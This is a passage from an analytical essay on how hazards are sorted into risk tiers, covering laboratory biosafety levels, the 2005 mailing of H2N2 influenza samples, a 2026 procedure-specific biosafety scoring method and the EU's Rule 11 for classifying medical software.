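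A fixed group protects nobody, however, if the laboratory cannot afford the containment it requires. A level 3 room with broken ventilation does not provide level 3 containment, and staff may trust it more than they should. Many countries where scrub typhus is common have little guidance of their own and borrow American or British rules, and donors often make funding conditional on specific containment standards. A hospital in the region where people catch the disease can then study it only if it meets requirements suited to a well-funded institute in Europe.

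Directive 2009/41/EC suggests a way to keep the benefits of both fixed tiers and case-by-case assessment. The fixed tier applies by default, but a laboratory with good evidence can ask the authority for lighter measures for a particular activity without waiting for a European list to be amended. Laboratories that cannot produce a sound assessment stay at the higher level. The arrangement requires an authority with enough expertise to reject weak applications.

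## The 2005 pandemic influenza samples: a tier that was too low

In the winter of 2004–05, thousands of clinical laboratories received live samples of the influenza virus that caused the 1957 pandemic. American guidance put the virus at biosafety level 2, the same level as seasonal flu. No laboratory reported an infection, but the US government concluded that the level was too low and raised it. Neither cautious rule, as usually worded, would have caught the mistake.

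### The test kits

American law requires clinical laboratories to show regularly that they can identify what is in a patient's specimen. Testing organisations send them samples without saying what is in them, then mark their answers. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) and three other organisations ran such tests, and Meridian Bioscience, a Cincinnati company, supplied the samples for all four. CAP asked for an influenza A virus but did not name a strain.

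Meridian chose an H2N2 virus. Viruses of this type started the 1957 pandemic, which killed an estimated one to four million people, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic flu virus from 1957 mistakenly sent to labs* (2005). They returned every year until 1968, when an H3N2 virus replaced them. *Destruction of influenza A (H2N2) proficiency testing samples* (2005), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that the kits were distributed from October 2004 to March 2005.

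The sources disagree about how many laboratories received the samples. The WHO counted 3,747 in 18 countries, but Infection Control Today's *WHO Statement on Distribution of a H2N2 Influenza Virus for Lab Testing* shows that this figure covered only CAP's kits. An alert from CDC (2005) put the number for all four organisations at about 6,500 in the United States alone. CDC later lowered the total to 4,614, according to a correction to CIDRAP News' *All H2N2 flu virus samples destroyed, CDC says* (2005). CDC's *Questions and Answers About the Influenza A (H2N2) Panels* counts samples instead of laboratories, with about 4,400 for clinical laboratories and 188 for other customers, such as makers of diagnostic tests. The 6,500 figure is close to the sum of CAP's 3,747 laboratories and the 2,750 that early press reports gave for the other organisations, so officials may have counted some laboratories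 twice.

A laboratory in British Columbia exposed the problem by accident when material from a kit got into a specimen of fluid from a patient's lungs on 22 February 2005. A month later, Canada's public health agency found that a genetic sequence from the specimen resembled H2N2, so the patient appeared to have a virus that had been gone for 37 years. The agency alerted CDC on 26 March and traced the virus to the kit by 8 April. CDC (2005) later confirmed that the viruses in the specimen and the kit were identical. The other laboratories had little reason to notice the problem, because they generally had to report only whether the virus was type A or type B.

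On 8 April, at the US government's request, CAP told its laboratories to destroy the samples, and the WHO publicly recommended the same four days later. Shipments had gone missing in Mexico, South Korea and Lebanon, according to CIDRAP News' *Some H2N2 virus samples lost in transit* (2005). The last ones outside the United States turned up at Beirut airport. On 3 May, CDC announced that the testing organisations had accounted for every sample and that there were no confirmed reports of related illness.

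The absence of infections is only weak evidence that level 2 was enough. By the 3/n rule used earlier for scrub typhus, no infections in 4,614 laboratories is compatible with a true rate of about one per 1,500 laboratories. At that rate, a second mailing of the same size would cause three infections on average. CDC also saw no need to test staff who had no symptoms, so a mild case in the autumn could have gone unnoticed. An outbreak would probably have been noticed, because laboratories send CDC the flu viruses they cannot identify, and CDC had received no H2 viruses that season. CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, thought years of growth in laboratories might have weakened the strain, but she had no proof.

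### How a handling level became evidence of safety

On 13 April, CAP's spokesman, Jared Schwartz, corrected early reports suggesting that somebody had mislabelled the virus (CIDRAP News, *Vendor thought H2N2 virus was safe, officials say*, 2005). He said that Meridian knew it had H2N2, found that the virus was at level 2, which made it legal to use in the kits, and believed it was safe. He added that CAP would have refused the strain despite its level. CAP had its own role to explain, but CDC's later chronology is consistent with Schwartz's account. It states that Meridian chose the virus in August 2004 and recognised its potential to cause disease only on 7 April 2005.

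Level 2 made sense while H2N2 was circulating. A technician infected at work added one case to an existing epidemic, and most people had already been exposed to the virus. The stored virus changed little after H2N2 stopped circulating in 1968, but by the spring of 2005 nobody aged 36 or under had ever been exposed to it in the community.

A simple model shows how a level can expire in this way. Suppose that one case infects R others when nobody is immune, and that a share s of the population is susceptible. One case then infects about R × s others, and an outbreak can grow when

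s > 1/R.

If R is 2, the outbreak can grow once more than half of the population is susceptible. If everybody was immune in 1968 and susceptible newborns replace 1.5% of the population each year, the susceptible share reaches half after about 33 years, in 2001. These numbers are only illustrative, since they ignore fading immunity and the partial protection that people may get from H3N2, which shares one of its two surface proteins with H2N2. But they show how a level could be right for three decades and then become wrong without anyone learning anything new about the virus.

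American guidance did not reflect this change. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) put all influenza A, B and C viruses in risk group 2 without distinguishing seasonal from pandemic strains, as it later acknowledged in *Recombinant DNA Research* (2009). Meridian then relied on the biosafety level to decide whether to mail the virus to thousands of laboratories that had no need of it, though biosafety levels were not designed for that decision.

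### One cause among ten

In September 2005, Thomas Hearn of CDC presented an analysis of the incident to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, which advises the US government on laboratory standards. The committee's *Draft Summary Report* (2005) credits the chart underlying the analysis to Hearn's colleague Dan Jernigan. The chart, *Distribution of a Non-Circulating, Human Influenza Virus (H2N2) for Proficiency Testing*, lists ten causal factors without ranking them. One is that the level 2 classification "facilitated" the choice of H2N2 as an alternative to H3N2.

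Meridian had used an H3N2 strain since 1989, but the chart suggests it wanted an alternative because some manufacturers' flu tests gave wrong results with the kits. One manufacturer, whose test had missed the virus in the kits, gave Meridian the H2N2 strain in December 2000. Gerberding guessed that Meridian chose it because it grew well and was easy to work with. The biosafety level therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to using H2N2 rather than been the reason Meridian chose it.

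Several other safeguards failed. Meridian's procedures did not require staff to report the change of strain to their superiors. Meridian told CAP in both September and October 2004 that the kits contained H3N2, because it reused information from earlier rounds. The October enquiry concerned a Canadian import permit, so the Canadian authorities had asked about the strain but received out-of-date information.

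Hearn's *Proficiency Testing for Infectious Disease Agents* (2005) matched the main problems with remedies. The last column below is an inference from the order of events.

| Problem | Remedy | Would the remedy alone have prevented the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| H2N2 was at level 2 | Move it to level 3 | Probably, since level 2 made it legal to use in the kits |
| Few people outside public health knew the danger of old strains | CDC helps review the organisms that testers use | Probably, if the review came before production |
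| CAP did not specify a strain | Give more specific instructions | Yes, if Meridian followed them |
| The kits contained live virus | Use inactivated virus where technically reasonable | Yes, although the kits would still have gone out |
| Manufacturers overlooked limits on passing on certain strains | Stress the importance of following such policies | Perhaps |
| Lists of recipients were inadequate | Improve the database | No, but it would have made the recall faster |

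The biosafety level was therefore an important cause, but not the only one. An accurate reply to CAP in October might have stopped at least the later kits from being sent, even with the virus still at level 2.

A higher level would have helped mainly by keeping the virus out of the kits. Gerberding said in CDC's *Update on Distribution of H2N2 Influenza Strain* (2005) that properly used level 2 precautions can also protect against this kind of exposure. The contaminated specimen in British Columbia shows that the virus could still end up where nobody expected it.

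### Why neither cautious rule would have been triggered

The highest-indicator rule assigns a high tier only when at least one indicator is high. NIH's risk groups depend on how serious a disease is and whether prevention or treatment is available. Neither criterion clearly put H2N2 in a higher group, because it had caused a much milder pandemic than the 1918 virus and antiviral drugs could treat it. The criteria did not include population immunity, so the rule would not have moved H2N2 to a higher group.

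The doubt rule applies only when someone is in doubt, and Meridian apparently wasn't, because the virus already had an official level. Without one, the company would have had to assess the virus itself and might have asked when it had last circulated. An existing label can suppress doubt, especially among non-experts who reasonably assume that experts have already assessed the risk.

Some experts did have doubts. CDC wrote that flu specialists from government and universities had been discussing the risks of various strains, including H2N2, "over the past year". At the briefing on 13 April, a reporter said several other countries already had the virus at level 3. Nancy Cox, the head of CDC's influenza branch, said her staff had been revising the guidance with NIH for several months. Level 2 remained in force while they worked.

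A stronger rule for doubtful cases would provisionally raise the biosafety level as soon as an official review begins. That might have kept H2N2 out of the kits if the review began before Meridian chose the virus in August 2004, but "over the past year" is too vague a date for the review to tell whether it did.

For the test kits, such a rule would have had almost no downside. Gerberding pointed out that laboratories could be tested on influenza without a strain that nobody had seen for years. In the earlier formula, C was close to zero, so even a very small chance of an outbreak justified the higher tier. Stricter rules could do more harm in research. In 2002 a government working group had recommended leaving potentially pandemic flu strains off the list of "select agents", which carry strict security rules, partly because the extra steps could delay vaccines and treatments in an emergency.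 A single tier for the virus had to cover both uses, although the government could have banned the virus from test kits without changing the rules for research.

### Level 3 and the problem of expiry

On 3 May 2005, CDC and NIH recommended biosafety level 3 for work with H2N2. The October version of the guidance, CDC and NIH's *Interim CDC-NIH Recommendation for Raising the Biosafety Level for Laboratory Work* (2005), lists as important considerations how many years ago a related virus last circulated and whether a population may be susceptible. It also calls for respirators and changes of clothing, but leaves weakened H2N2 vaccine strains at level 2. For other laboratory-made combinations of flu viruses, it advises higher containment when there is too little data to assess the risk.

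The new criteria address the right problem, but they don't specify how long a strain must have been out of circulation or how large the susceptible population must be, so somebody still has to decide when the strain should move to a higher tier.

NIH took another four years to move H2N2 from risk group 2 to risk group 3. In its 2009 notice, NIH explained that the virus had not circulated for over forty years, so many people probably lacked immunity. Group 3 was still an awkward fit, because NIH describes it as "high individual risk but low community risk" and the main concern with H2N2 was the risk to the community. In the same notice, NIH expected an escape of H2N2 to endanger the public more than an escape of H5N1 bird flu, which kills a far larger share of the people it infects.

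Canada has since linked a rule for uncertain cases to this kind of change. The current directive from the Public Health Agency of Canada classifies an existing flu virus as "new or emerging" if it returns to a population with little or no immunity. Any such strain without a risk group must be handled at level 3 until the authorities have assessed it. H2N2 is excluded from the seasonal strains that laboratories may handle at level 2.

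One incident cannot show how often tiers go out of date. This one was discovered only because a kit contaminated a patient's specimen and a laboratory then examined the virus closely. Similar mistakes may have gone unnoticed, and nobody seems to have counted how many listed organisms have outdated levels, or how many have stayed at the right level for decades. The case is a reason to check old tiers, but not to raise them all. A similar check would make sense if a developer placed an AI model in a low tier as a chatbot and a customer later connected it to a company's payment system.

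Hearn's recommendations included a yearly reassessment of stored organisms and a system for notifying their holders when a biosafety level changes. Notification helps only after someone has changed the level. A yearly reassessment could reveal the problem sooner, but not if the supplier only looks up the listed level, since Meridian would have found level 2 every year until 2005. The record would need to state the reason for the level, such as "most people are immune", so that a reviewer can check whether it is still true.

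## A 2026 method that sets laboratory containment by the highest-scoring factor

Critics of fixed risk groups want laboratories to assess each procedure, but guidance mostly leaves the method to the laboratory. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) provides written rules for these assessments. Assessors apply the highest-indicator rule to the procedure, add a count of aggravating factors, and combine the result with the organism's risk group. Some of the published examples depart from the rules, and when the article came out, a test of whether different assessors would reach the same level was planned but had not been done.

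### How a procedure gets its level

The assessor looks up the organism's risk group, lists every procedure in the planned work, and scores each one on three parameters.

| Score | Aerosol generation | Volume | Bacteria or virus particles per ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minimal | Under 10 ml | Under 1 million |
| Moderate | Moderate, contained | 10–100 ml | 1 million to 100 million |
| High | High, uncontained | Over 100 ml | Over 100 million |

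The highest of the three scores becomes the procedure's score. Sonication, which breaks cells open with sound waves and releases fine droplets, scores high even in a 5 ml tube. The highest-scoring procedure sets the score for the whole assessment, and the assessor then reads the biosafety level from a matrix.

| Risk group | Low score | Moderate score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BSL-1 | BSL-1 | BSL-2, for the high-scoring step only |
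| 2 | BSL-2 | BSL-2 | BSL-2+ |
| 3 | BSL-2+ on four conditions, otherwise BSL-3 | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| 3, attenuated | BSL-2+ | BSL-2+ or BSL-3 | BSL-3 |
| 4 | BSL-4 | BSL-4 | BSL-4 |

BSL-2+ is a BSL-2 laboratory with some BSL-3 precautions. In the matrix, changing the risk group can move the result from BSL-1 to BSL-4, while changing the procedure moves it by at most one full level. The matrix therefore doesn't support Cena-Diez's description of exposure from the procedure as the "primary determinant" of containment.

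A practical advantage of taking the highest score is that every combination gets a result. The 50 ml *Orientia* culture at ten million bacteria per ml, which fitted none of the definitions proposed in 2019, scores moderate under this method unless the work creates a lot of aerosol.

The rule ignores combined effects. A laboratory handling 90 ml of a group 2 organism at 90 million per ml, with moderate aerosol, needs only BSL-2 because all three parameters are moderate. Sonicating 5 ml of the same organism at 100,000 per ml requires BSL-2+, although the first sample holds about 16,000 times as many organisms. Stricter containment for sonication may be correct, because it puts far more of the liquid into the air. But the thresholds are not evidence for this, since Cena-Diez calls them "operational heuristics" that still need checking against measurements of exposure.

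### Nine factors and a count of two

The assessor next checks nine factors: volume, concentration, aerosol generation, how often staff do the work, how well the organism survives outside a host, the operator's experience, supervision, infrastructure, and past incidents. If two or more are unfavourable, the assessor must consider a higher level, such as BSL-3 instead of BSL-2+, but doesn't have to adopt it, even if all nine are unfavourable.

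A counting rule tolerates a single mistake better than the highest-indicator rule does. If each of the nine factors has a probability a of looking unfavourable by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of a false trigger is

1 − (1 − a)^9 − 9a(1 − a)^8.

When a is 5%, this comes to about 7%, compared with 37% if one factor were enough.

The drawback of counting is that one serious problem isn't enough by itself. A laboratory whose only fault is inadequate containment equipment has a count of one, while a well-equipped laboratory that works every week with a hardy organism has a count of two. Daily and weekly work both count as unfavourable, so most routine laboratories start with a count of one. Cena-Diez acknowledges that infrastructure and aerosols may deserve more weight than frequency, and proposes asking experts to set the weights.

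The assessment counts volume, concentration and aerosol generation twice. They set the procedure's score, and they appear again among the nine factors with the same thresholds. For example, if the work uses 150 ml of a group 2 virus at a billion particles per ml, either the volume or the concentration is enough to make the score high, which leads to BSL-2+. Both then count as unfavourable factors, so the assessor must consider BSL-3 without having learned anything new about the work.

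Despite the repetition, the count is useful because it distinguishes cases with one high parameter from cases with three, even though both get the same highest score. A cleaner rule would leave out the parameter that set the score, so the 150 ml of virus, with two high readings, would have a count of one. Neither version helps with the 90 ml flask, because a moderate reading doesn't count as unfavourable.

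Cena-Diez illustrates the method with six cases, two of which have two parts, making eight assessments. In all five assessments with at least two unfavourable factors, the final level is the one the matrix gives without escalation. For example, work with 500 ml batches of a gene-therapy virus has four unfavourable factors but stays at BSL-2+, with a remark that some institutions recommend BSL-3. The counting rule therefore didn't change any published result. It could have changed the tuberculosis case, but the count there is wrong.

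### The worked cases against the written rules

In the tuberculosis case, a diagnostic laboratory grows *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, a group 3 organism, on plates in a safety cabinet. The procedures score low. Cena-Diez labels both the daily frequency and the bacterium's high environmental stability as unfavourable, but then reports "only 1" unfavourable factor and does not apply the escalation rule. A count of two would have required the assessor to consider BSL-3.

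The method is inconsistent about whether this case qualifies for BSL-2+. A note under the matrix allows BSL-2+ for low-scoring work with any group 3 organism if there is a written justification, approval by the institution's biosafety committee, enhanced protective measures, and documented staff competence. The instructions for the same step also require the organism to be attenuated, which this one isn't.

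Routine infection of cells with ordinary HIV, also in group 3, scores moderate, so the matrix requires BSL-3. Cena-Diez assigns BSL-2+ because HIV does not spread through the air, the volume is small and all the work takes place in a cabinet. These reasons are sensible, but the rules do not allow a lower level on those grounds. Airborne spread is not one of the three parameters or the nine factors. The list of factors describes favourable conditions, such as an operator with over two years' experience, but the decision rule counts only the unfavourable ones.

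The third discrepancy is in a case about producing a lentiviral vector (a disabled virus, derived from HIV, that carries genes into cells), where a volume of 50–100 ml counts as unfavourable although the threshold is over 100 ml. The level would be BSL-2+ either way because three other factors are unfavourable.

The supplement contains the complete assessments and may give reasons that the article's summaries omit. For HIV, the article itself offers a good answer, because its definition of an attenuated group 3 organism includes "confirmed absence of airborne transmissibility". European law also already lets member states drop some level 3 measures for HIV. If HIV belongs in the attenuated row, BSL-2+ is allowed, but Cena-Diez lists it as wild-type and able to replicate, so it is hard to call it attenuated. Renaming the row "attenuated or not airborne" would remove the conflict.

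Other guidance on tuberculosis partly supports the worked case and partly conflicts with it. A 2012 WHO manual already bases precautions for tuberculosis laboratories on defined procedures. LabCE's *BSL-2 Enhanced*, a training-course page, describes a guideline under which work with the bacterium may proceed in an enhanced BSL-2 laboratory when no BSL-3 laboratory is available, though the worked case does not depend on that exception. George Washington University's *Tuberculosis (TB)* recommends BSL-3 for growing and manipulating cultures, and BSL-2 for work on patients' specimens that produces no aerosol. Emory University's *Mycobacterium Tuberculosis* also recommends BSL-3 for handling cultures. The worked case includes transferring bacteria between cultures, so it fits poorly with both universities' recommendations.

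None of these results is obviously dangerous, and an experienced biosafety officer might defend each of them. But the two discrepancies that matter both lead to less containment than the rules strictly require, and a second assessor who applied the rules literally would have reached a different level. This is a serious problem because the method is mainly meant to make assessments reproducible.

### BSL-2+ and the case for an intermediate tier

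In Cena-Diez's version, BSL-2+ requires a safety cabinet for all procedures, double gloves, eye protection, respirators for work that creates aerosols, documented training, and approval by the biosafety committee. It only recommends lower air pressure in the room and filtered exhaust air, both of which BSL-3 requires.

An intermediate tier makes mistakes near a boundary less serious. If the only choices are BSL-2 and BSL-3, an error in either direction means a whole level of missing or unnecessary containment. With BSL-2+ in between, many errors will be about half that size. But it also adds a boundary for assessors to disagree about. *A Standardized Protocol for Efficient and Reliable Quality Control of Brain Registration* offers a rough comparison from the checking of brain scans. It notes that studies with two ratings, such as pass and fail, reached agreement scores of 0.93 to 0.96, while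 those with three or more reached 0.39 to 0.85. Raters found the middle category, "maybe", the hardest.

BSL-2+ is also not an official level, so institutions define it for themselves. College of Charleston's *Biosafety Levels (BSL), Risk, and Containment*, for example, gives it its own column beside BSL-1 and BSL-2. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Recent virus research should raise alarm* (2025), the virologists Ian Lipkin and Ralph Baric called the designation unstandardized and insufficient for potentially dangerous respiratory viruses. They were responding to researchers' use of a "BSL-2 plus" laboratory to study a newly discovered bat coronavirus that can infect human cells, though they accepted that the work had apparently met national standards.

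Containment practice commonly varies even among specialists. Begovoeva, Nonno and colleagues (2026), in *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*, surveyed 31 laboratories that test for prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease and its fatal human form. Eighteen laboratories used BSL-3 as their highest level, and 11 used BSL-2, five of them with extra measures. Two had not determined their level. Only 19 had done a biosafety risk assessment, so at least ten had chosen a level without one. Some of the variation reflects differences in the work, since the three laboratories that infect animals all used BSL-3. Begovoeva and colleagues conclude that diagnostic work with prions needs a combination of level 2 and level 3 measures, which is the kind of case an intermediate tier is meant for.

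BSL-2+ is less useful where the law does not recognise it. Cena-Diez advises institutions there to use BSL-3 whenever the method's result is BSL-2+. European law has no intermediate level, apart from the relaxed measures for organisms such as HIV. A European laboratory that followed this advice would therefore still have to handle tuberculosis at BSL-3. It would also have to produce its group 2 lentiviral vector at BSL-3, which is stricter than both the legal minimum and the method's result.

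### What happens when something is unknown

The method has three "pause points", two of which deal with uncertainty. The assessor must stop and consult the biosafety committee if the organism has no risk group, and must flag a procedure for expert advice if the amount of aerosol it creates is unknown. The third pause point requires full committee review if the result is BSL-3 or BSL-4, or if a separate risk table gives a very high result.

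Pausing the work is safer than guessing a tier, provided that the work really does wait. Unlike the doubt rule, a pause gives the organism no provisional tier, so the outcome depends entirely on the committee. The bat coronavirus would probably have triggered the first pause because it was newly discovered, but a local committee had apparently already approved that work.

The method has no pause point for other unknowns, such as an unmeasured concentration or untested survival on surfaces. When a procedure falls near the line between two scores, Cena-Diez tells assessors to document their judgement and consider the number of unfavourable factors rather than automatically choose the higher score. An outdated risk group would also go unnoticed. In 2004, H2N2 was officially in risk group 2, so the method would not have required a pause, and low-scoring work would have needed only BSL-2. The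 method requires a review at least once a year but does not assess population immunity.

CDC's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026), a spreadsheet for clinical and public health laboratories, takes the opposite approach. It raises scores when there is doubt but does not let the highest score set the result. Assessors score six factors that affect the likelihood of an incident and two that affect its consequences, each from 1 to 4. If an organism's stability or transmissibility is unknown, that factor gets a 4. If assessors can't rule out a high-risk pathogen, the severity score goes up. The spreadsheet then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up likelihood and consequence separately.

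Adding weighted scores reduces the effect of a single bad one. Engineering controls, such as cabinets and ventilation, carry 15% of the likelihood total. A laboratory with the worst score for them and the best score for everything else gets 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.45, near the bottom of the scale. Under the highest-indicator rule it would get 4. The weights also determine how much the doubt rule changes each total. Scoring an unknown transmissibility as 4 instead of 1 adds 0.6 to the likelihood total, while the same change to severity adds 2.4 to the consequence total.

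CDC intends the spreadsheet for ranking risks and does not present the scores as a substitute for required containment levels. According to the user guide, nobody has externally validated the criteria and weights, and different assessors may get inconsistent results.

### Would two assessors agree?

Cena-Diez argues that the method is valid because its components come from ten official documents, the six cases cover a range of organisms and procedures, and their results agree with American and WHO guidance. The agreement is weak evidence because the ten documents include that same guidance, so some agreement was to be expected. The tuberculosis case also casts doubt on how complete the agreement is. Cena-Diez acknowledges having chosen the cases and picked mostly clear-cut ones.

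The missing test would have at least ten biosafety professionals from three or more institutions assess the same 10 to 15 scenarios. The target is a kappa of at least 0.60. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If assessors agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share e by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

In an example from another field, *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase* reports that pairs of curators agreed on 87.3% of predictions, compared with 36.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.80. With the same level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to agreement on about 75% of cases, so two assessors could meet the target while assigning different levels to one procedure in four. In its basic form, kappa also gives a disagreement between BSL-2 and BSL-2+ the same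 weight as one between BSL-1 and BSL-4, and it cannot show which assessor is right.

No published study appears to have measured how consistently biosafety staff assign levels to the same procedures. The closest study, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), is about deliberate misuse. In it, 18 experienced reviewers rated the risk of four real student projects and chose among eight safeguards, including better biosafety measures such as a higher biosafety level. For two of the projects, the risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Pairs of reviewers agreed on about 60% of the safeguards.

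That 60% agreement is close to chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight safeguards, or about 30%. Two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.05. However, the projects were borderline, and the reviewers worked alone and could not ask the researchers questions, so real committees may do better. A method that sends its hardest cases to a committee can still get different decisions depending on who happens to be on it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of experts would stop a project, a randomly chosen committee of five has a 24% chance of including none of them.

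Clear instructions and training can improve agreement considerably. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared inexperienced raters who used the same tool to judge bias in clinical trials. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training and from 0.93 to 1.00 after standardized training. Cena-Diez's written thresholds might also improve agreement, but the planned test will need to separate their effect from that of the assessors' training. For example, a second group with similar training could assess the scenarios without the method.

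The test may also be too small. *Semi-Quantitative Biosecurity Assessment Framework Targeting Prevention of the Introduction and Establishment* describes a scoring system for disease control on dairy farms. It reports that a scoring guide raised a related measure of agreement from below 0.50 to 0.60, but with six raters on a single farm, the confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 0.83. The paper recommends at least 30 varied observations, two to three times as many as Cena-Diez plans. Only two of the planned scenarios have to be deliberately ambiguous, so a good overall kappa could come mostly from cases that any assessor would find easy.

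## Medical software in Europe: the strictest rule applies

Cena-Diez's method takes the highest of several scores, but laboratories don't have to use it. EU law on medical devices has a similar rule that is binding. When several classification rules fit a product, the strictest one sets its class. Together with a separate rule for software, this has left little medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The European Commission's evaluation found that some software had moved to a higher class unnecessarily. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new rule that starts software in the lowest class, but read literally, the rule would leave no software in that class.

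### What changes above class I

The Medical Device Regulation took effect on 26 May 2021. It sorts devices into class I (low risk), class IIa (low to medium), class IIb (medium to high) and class III (high). All devices must meet the same general safety and performance requirements, so the class mostly determines who checks that they do. The maker of class I software declares for itself that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the company's quality system and technical documentation.

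COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, explains that in a higher class, the notified body also samples more of the documentation and the manufacturer reports on safety more often. Class III devices and class IIb implants also need a clinical investigation (a study on patients) unless an exception applies, such as when the product is equivalent to one already on the market.

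The step from class I to IIa is therefore larger than the step from IIa to IIb. The manufacturer has to find an outside examiner, pay it and wait for its review, and AI software generally becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act. Moving from IIa to IIb mostly adds more of the same scrutiny.

### Rule 11 and the rule for overlaps

Annex VIII of the regulation contains 22 classification rules, preceded by "implementing rules" on how to use them. Implementing rule 3.5 is the highest-indicator rule. If several rules, or several parts of the same rule, fit a device's intended purpose, the strictest applies. Under implementing rule 3.3, software that drives or influences another device takes that device's class, so a program that steers a surgical robot has the same class as the robot.

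Most other medical software falls under Rule 11.

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where the decision may cause serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where the decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
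| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

A few products have stricter rules of their own. Contraception apps are in class IIb under Rule 15. Software that treats patients is in class III under Rule 22 if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines their care.

Rule 3.5 compares legal descriptions rather than noisy measurements, so the earlier false-alarm formula doesn't carry over directly. A program ends up in the wrong class because a rule describes it badly, rather than because of a bad sample, as a lake might. Taking the maximum still puts a product with several functions in the class of its most serious one. If a program has nine trivial medical functions and one serious one, the manufacturer has to take all ten through the procedure for the serious one unless it sells them separately.

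Unlike the classification rules for biological agents, Annex VIII has no rule for cases of doubt. If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about the class, the national authority decides, and it isn't required to choose the higher class when the answer is unclear.

### The melanoma scanner

Software can control hardware and still have a medical purpose of its own. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) gives the example of a program that drives a near-infrared laser scanner and analyses the scanner's images for melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads. The guidance is official but not legally binding. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of national authorities and has a Commission official as its chair.

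The scanner sends energy outside the visible spectrum into the skin, so it falls in class IIa under Rule 10, which covers diagnostic equipment. Because the software drives the scanner, rule 3.3 puts the software in class IIa too.

The software also provides information for a diagnosis, so Rule 11 applies. If it misses a melanoma, the doctor may send the patient home, and the cancer may spread. Because that decision may cause death, Rule 11 puts the software in class III. The other rule that fits the product puts it in a lower class, but under rule 3.5 the stricter classification applies, so the software is in class III.

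If the program only drove the scanner and left the doctor to interpret the images, it would stay in class IIa. Adding the analysis raises it two classes, to class III, and makes the clinical investigation necessary. COCIR objects that hardware diagnosing melanoma without software would be in class IIb at most, so the regulation treats the same diagnosis as riskier when software makes it.

The step from a missed melanoma to a death is the part of this classification most open to challenge. A dermatologist who looks at the mole herself may catch the mistake, and a manufacturer could argue that its program only contributes to her decision. Regulators do distinguish between software that "drives" a patient's care and software that only "informs" it. That argument might lower the program to class IIb or IIa, but not to class I, because the program still provides information for a diagnosis.

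### Severity without probability

Rule 11 moves software into higher risk classes in two ways. Any program that informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, even if a wrong answer would do no harm. The program then moves above class IIa if the decision "may cause" serious enough harm, regardless of how likely that harm is.

Suppose one in 200 scanned moles is a melanoma. A program that catches 95% of melanomas misses one in every 4,000 scans, while a program that catches 99.9% misses one in every 200,000. The second program misses one-fiftieth as many melanomas, but both are in class III because the worst outcome of a wrong decision is the same.

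The earlier formula combines the probability of danger with the losses from over-classification (C) and under-classification (L). Rule 11 uses only the severity of the harm, which is part of L. In practice it works like a doubt rule with no minimum amount of doubt, since any harm that nobody can exclude counts. Most medical decisions can lead to death through some chain of events. A program that underestimates someone's cholesterol, for example, might delay treatment and contribute to a heart attack ten years later. The class then depends on how far the assessor follows that chain, and two assessors may stop at different points.

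Evidence of good performance doesn't lower the class either, because even ten years of nearly faultless use would not change what a wrong decision may cause. The manufacturer can get a lower class by changing the intended purpose, though, because implementing rule 3.1 bases classification on the purpose the manufacturer states. A product with good data and an honest label can therefore get a higher class than one with no data and a vaguer label.

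### How much software moved up

The law firm Osborne Clarke writes that the broad wording of Rule 11 put many products in a higher class than expected, often IIa or IIb. RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that a speaker at its MedCon conference described the vast majority of medical software on the market as class IIa or above. COCIR claims that the rule has "almost eliminated" class I software.

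Practitioners and lobbyists supplied these descriptions without counts, and the descriptions show how software was classified but not whether the classification was right. The best support for calling it over-classification is the Commission's evaluation, which, as Osborne Clarke reports, found that the software rules had sometimes led to "unnecessary up-classification". *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for a rule that prevents "systematic up-classification". That is a much stronger claim than the Commission's, and Bitkom has more to gain from exaggerating.

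Class III appears to be almost unused for software. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software products in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and take the implant's class under rule 3.3. None was in class III because of Rule 11, although a literal reading of that rule would put software that detects melanoma or stroke there.

Manufacturers may have avoided such products or described them more modestly, or notified bodies may have read "may cause death" narrowly. The database was also incomplete, because the EU had repeatedly delayed its mandatory use. The count therefore can't show that the rule kept melanoma software off the market, but it suggests that most of the burden of Rule 11 so far has come from the boundary between class I and class IIa.

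### Too few examiners

That cost depends on how quickly notified bodies can work. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices, in a region with more than 38,000 medical technology companies. About 90% of the companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. Far fewer notified bodies existed when the regulation took effect, which created a bottleneck.

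The EU responded by extending the deadlines for products already on sale under the old law to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. The extension was needed because of a risk of shortages, which the Commission blames on stricter requirements that also cover existing products, the limited capacity of notified bodies, and manufacturers who were not ready. Over-classified software adds to the queue, but it can't explain the whole delay.

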